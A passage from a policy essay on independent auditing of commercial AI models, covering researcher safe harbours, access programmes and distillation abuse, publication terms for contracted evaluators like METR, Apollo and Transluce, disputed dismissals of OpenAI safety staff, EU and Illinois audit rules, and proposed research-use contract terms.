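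None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appears to have adopted HackerOne's text, or both of the promises Longpre and colleagues proposed. OpenAI's 2024 extension is therefore the closest thing to a research safe harbour at a leading provider. An academic studying jailbreaks could cite it with some confidence, but a reporter using a script to test ChatGPT for sex bias could not.

### Access programmes and the cost of abuse

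Access programmes make research cheaper but not necessarily safer for the researcher. Anthropic, for example, offers 10,000 scientists free access to Claude for up to a year. Verified principal investigators, who lead research groups, qualify and can add their teams. A reporter, or a doctoral student whose supervisor isn't interested, would need to get access another way. Anthropic also has a $5 million grant programme for independent research into how AI affects users' wellbeing. The offer to scientists mainly supports research done with Claude, and a free subscription does not waive any of the provider's terms unless the provider says so.

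Some applicants to the older programmes that Longpre and colleagues described never heard back. They could either keep waiting or start the study through an ordinary account and risk losing that account.

Providers that relax their rules for researchers have good reason to check applicants carefully, because distillers are likely to pose as researchers. In February 2026 Anthropic announced stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called "the pathways most commonly exploited" for opening fraudulent accounts.

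The stricter checks prompted by this abuse also make access harder for honest applicants. A professor at a well-known university can probably supply whatever documents Anthropic wants, but an independent researcher or a small charity may struggle. Anthropic has not said how many honest applicants the checks delay or turn away. It has reported people lying about who they were, but has not said that any approved research project turned out to be a front for distillation.

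Identity checks address the lying, but they would not stop a genuine academic from passing the answers to a company, as Kogan did with Facebook data. A cap of 20,000 requests per approved project, enough for the audit of names, would limit the damage from both. Under that cap, the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed would have needed at least this many projects:

- DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges: 150,000 / 20,000 = 7.5, so 8 projects
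- MiniMax, 13 million exchanges: 13,000,000 / 20,000 = 650 projects
- Alibaba, 151 million exchanges: 151,000,000 / 20,000 = 7,550 projects

A distiller might hide eight false projects from a reviewer, but hiding hundreds would be very hard, even if the reviewer were careless. The cap would be too low for auditors to also use the provider's model as a grader. They should grade with an open model on their own computers, or ask for a separate allowance limited to very short answers, such as a single score, which would be poor training data.

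### Who controls what a contracted evaluator publishes

Contracted evaluation largely solves the copying problem, because the provider knows the evaluators, controls the computers and can forbid them to take anything away. It also gives the provider a say over what the public learns. The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm developers' safety claims, test them with independent methods and supplement the developers' expertise, "where appropriate". In practice, the developer usually decides when an assessment is appropriate.

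OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors in November 2025. Assessors may use their work in non-commercial research only if they leave out OpenAI's confidential information and get written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything assessors discover by using those models. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but those that protect trade secrets last longer.

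A model counts as unreleased if the public doesn't have that particular version on the planned publication date. Suppose an assessor finds that an early version gives dangerous medical advice, and OpenAI fixes the problem before launch. The faulty version never reaches the public, so the assessor needs OpenAI's permission to describe the fault. OpenAI could reasonably say that the public is safe from a version it never released, but researchers would still learn from the fault, especially if the fix turned out to be incomplete.

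METR (2025) gave a rare example of what this kind of review changes. OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download, and had tested whether a malicious person could retrain it to be dangerous. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's contract required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its own account. The approval process did not change METR's conclusions, but at OpenAI's request METR removed one passage comparing OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft that OpenAI regarded as confidential.

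METR disclosed that one deleted passage concerned how OpenAI had responded to a request for clear criteria for calling a model dangerous. That request was the only one of METR's six most urgent recommendations that METR considered just partly addressed. Readers could still see the criticism, but not all of the evidence for it.

The embedded pilots of November 2026 have somewhat better publication terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's summary of its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

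Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, sets out similar terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* for a six-week project starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide on any requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI grants and which it declines. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

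Transluce also accepted a more serious restriction. It may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. Instead, it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the board that oversees OpenAI. This is a reasonable way to protect an unreleased product, and it is better than no test. But if an internal model behaved badly, the public would have to rely on the committee to act.

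Publication can also be delayed. In September OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay for repairs is normal in computer security, but without a limit, a provider could keep postponing an embarrassing report by saying it was still working on the repair.

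These contracts also leave most auditors without the best access. OpenAI chose four organisations for its pilot. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence criticised a system where companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Using contracted evaluators improves on that, but the company still chooses them.

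### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to explain what they know, so a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 mattered to people outside the company.

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

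Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR.

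According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called the violations a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

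Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and Korbak's explanation rests on a conversation. Wang's account makes it harder to explain all the dismissals as a single response to METR, but METR could still have been the reason in Korbak's case. An employee whose job legitimately includes talking to an evaluator could also share something the company had not authorised.

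The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, naming it one of its four embedded assessors in November. It is harder to judge whether auditors lost access. The assessors can see much that outsiders normally can't, but critics told NPR that the rules on speaking to staff were too tight. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

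Apollo also may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but an employee's warning might never appear in the report if the proof is in a system that Apollo can't see. Whatever the real reason for Korbak's dismissal, some of his former colleagues may now hesitate to volunteer such a warning, and a safe harbour that protects only the auditor would not help them.

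### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any systemic risks they find. The Act lets developers do this testing themselves. The European Commission can also evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access through an API or to the source code. Those experts work for the Commission, so this power gives no rights to a university group that wants to do its own research.

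The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

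Signatories also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to models already on the market. This includes reasoning traces, where they exist, and versions with the fewest safeguards. The code leaves much open, including how many evaluators are adequate and how much time they get.

The most useful part for auditors is the signatories' promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. This combines the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues wanted, with a shorter publication delay.

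But the promise appears to cover only evaluators the company has accepted under its own published criteria, so someone who never applied or was rejected can't clearly rely on it. The code also concerns systemic risks, and the four that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An audit of whether a chatbot's advice to tenants varies with their names would probably fall outside it. Vetted access under the Digital Services Act covers more subjects, but it gives researchers data without protecting their accounts.

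A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but do not require such audits.

A required annual audit has a big advantage over a voluntary pilot, because the developer can't cancel it after an unwelcome report. It could also help outside auditors indirectly if the official auditor examined how often the developer's filters block legitimate research. But the American audit duty gives no direct protection to auditors who weren't invited, because a developer that must hire one auditor can still close another's account. The European code protects only auditors who apply and are accepted.

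### Narrower terms

Providers could help uninvited auditors without waiting for lawmakers by changing their contracts. The simplest way would be a standard research-use addendum, a short document that any customer could accept on top of the normal terms. It might contain these conditions:

- The customer may send up to 20,000 requests by script, through the API or the consumer app, and may store the answers.
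- The customer may publish any findings, including unfavourable ones, with enough examples for readers to check them.
- The customer may train private models to analyse the answers, but may not release or sell a model trained on them.
- The customer may share the full set of answers only with people who accept the same conditions.
- The provider will not suspend the account for activity that these conditions allow.

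The addendum would make the journalist's test of 1,000 prompts about pay rises lawful and let the university group train its grading classifier on Claude's answers. If several providers adopted identical wording, a university lawyer could approve a five-model audit after reading one document. The addendum would not permit jailbreaking, which carries different risks and probably still needs separate permission.

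A customer could abuse the addendum by accepting it hundreds of times, so the provider would have to verify each customer's identity, and auditors could not stay anonymous. The limit on sharing would also weaken replication slightly, because readers could not download all the answers. That limit would be worth accepting for reasoning traces, but a provider could safely allow open publication of 20,000 short replies about deposits and pay rises.

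A more modest change would limit the anti-distillation term to training models that compete with the provider's. OpenAI's ban already works roughly this way, and Anthropic could drop its wider requirement for authorisation. That would let an academic use outputs to train a model that predicts crop yields. It would not help a journalist, whose problem is the ban on automation. The term would still need to define a competing model, for example as a general-purpose assistant that the customer offers to others.

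The restriction might work better if it applied to releasing a model rather than training one. An academic could then distil a commercial chatbot privately, measure whether the student had lost the teacher's safeguards, publish the result and delete the student. The provider would face little competition from a model nobody else could use. A commercial laboratory could exploit the same rule by training a model privately and using it to produce data for its next product, so the exception should exclude commercial developers and keep the cap on requests.

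A public-interest exception would be more flexible than a list of approved institutions because it could protect any test that informs the public about a product, including tests by journalists and anonymous testers. But somebody would have to decide what the public interest is. A provider could reject the most damaging audits, while a court's decision may come years after the model has disappeared. Distillers could also invoke the exception, since publicly releasing a cheap model arguably serves the public. The exception should therefore cover publishing findings and expressly exclude distributing a model.

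Notice before suspension would also help auditors by giving them time to explain an unusual pattern of requests. Providers can fairly object that distillers could use that time to collect more outputs. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba made nearly three million exchanges a day at its peak, so five days' notice would have allowed almost 15 million more at that rate. But the campaign used more than 3,500 accounts, so the average was fewer than 860 exchanges per account per day. At that rate, giving one verified account five days' notice would allow about 4,300 exchanges. The provider could reduce that number by slowing the account down while a person reviewed the case, and could keep the right to act immediately against linked networks of unverified accounts.

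### Protecting both sides' secrets

Providers want to hide their models' reasoning traces and how their filters work. Auditors sometimes want to hide their identities. They sometimes want to hide their test questions too, because a provider that knows the questions can train its next model to answer them well.

A secure environment like those for vetted researchers would protect the traces, and the auditor could send prompts from inside it. This would suit a study of how often a model detects that it is being tested, since the published result is mostly a percentage. It would be a poor way to test the consumer app, because the provider would know who was sending the prompts.

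Providers can also protect an auditor's questions by not storing them. OpenAI says it has offered assessors "zero-data retention where needed". But without a record of the requests, a provider loses much of its evidence if an assessor turns out to be distilling the model, so it is unlikely to offer this to assessors it doesn't know.

A sealed register could protect an auditor who uses ordinary accounts. Before the study starts, the auditor gives a neutral body, such as another university, a file listing the test questions, the planned number of requests and the accounts involved. The auditor also sends the provider a hash of the file, a short code that anyone with the file can calculate but that does not reveal its contents. If a filter flags one of the accounts, the provider asks the neutral body whether it is registered. If it is, the provider slows the account down instead of closing it.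 After the study is published, the auditor releases the file. The provider can then recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody changed the plan, and compare the plan with its own logs.

The provider would learn of the audit too late to tailor its answers, and the auditor could not easily collect more than planned without being caught. The hash proves only that the plan existed, not that the auditor was honest, so the register would still need a cap on requests and identity checks by the neutral body. The provider would also have to waive its rule on accurate account details. It would be allowed to ask only about accounts its filters had already flagged, because otherwise it could ask about every new customer and quickly find all the testers.
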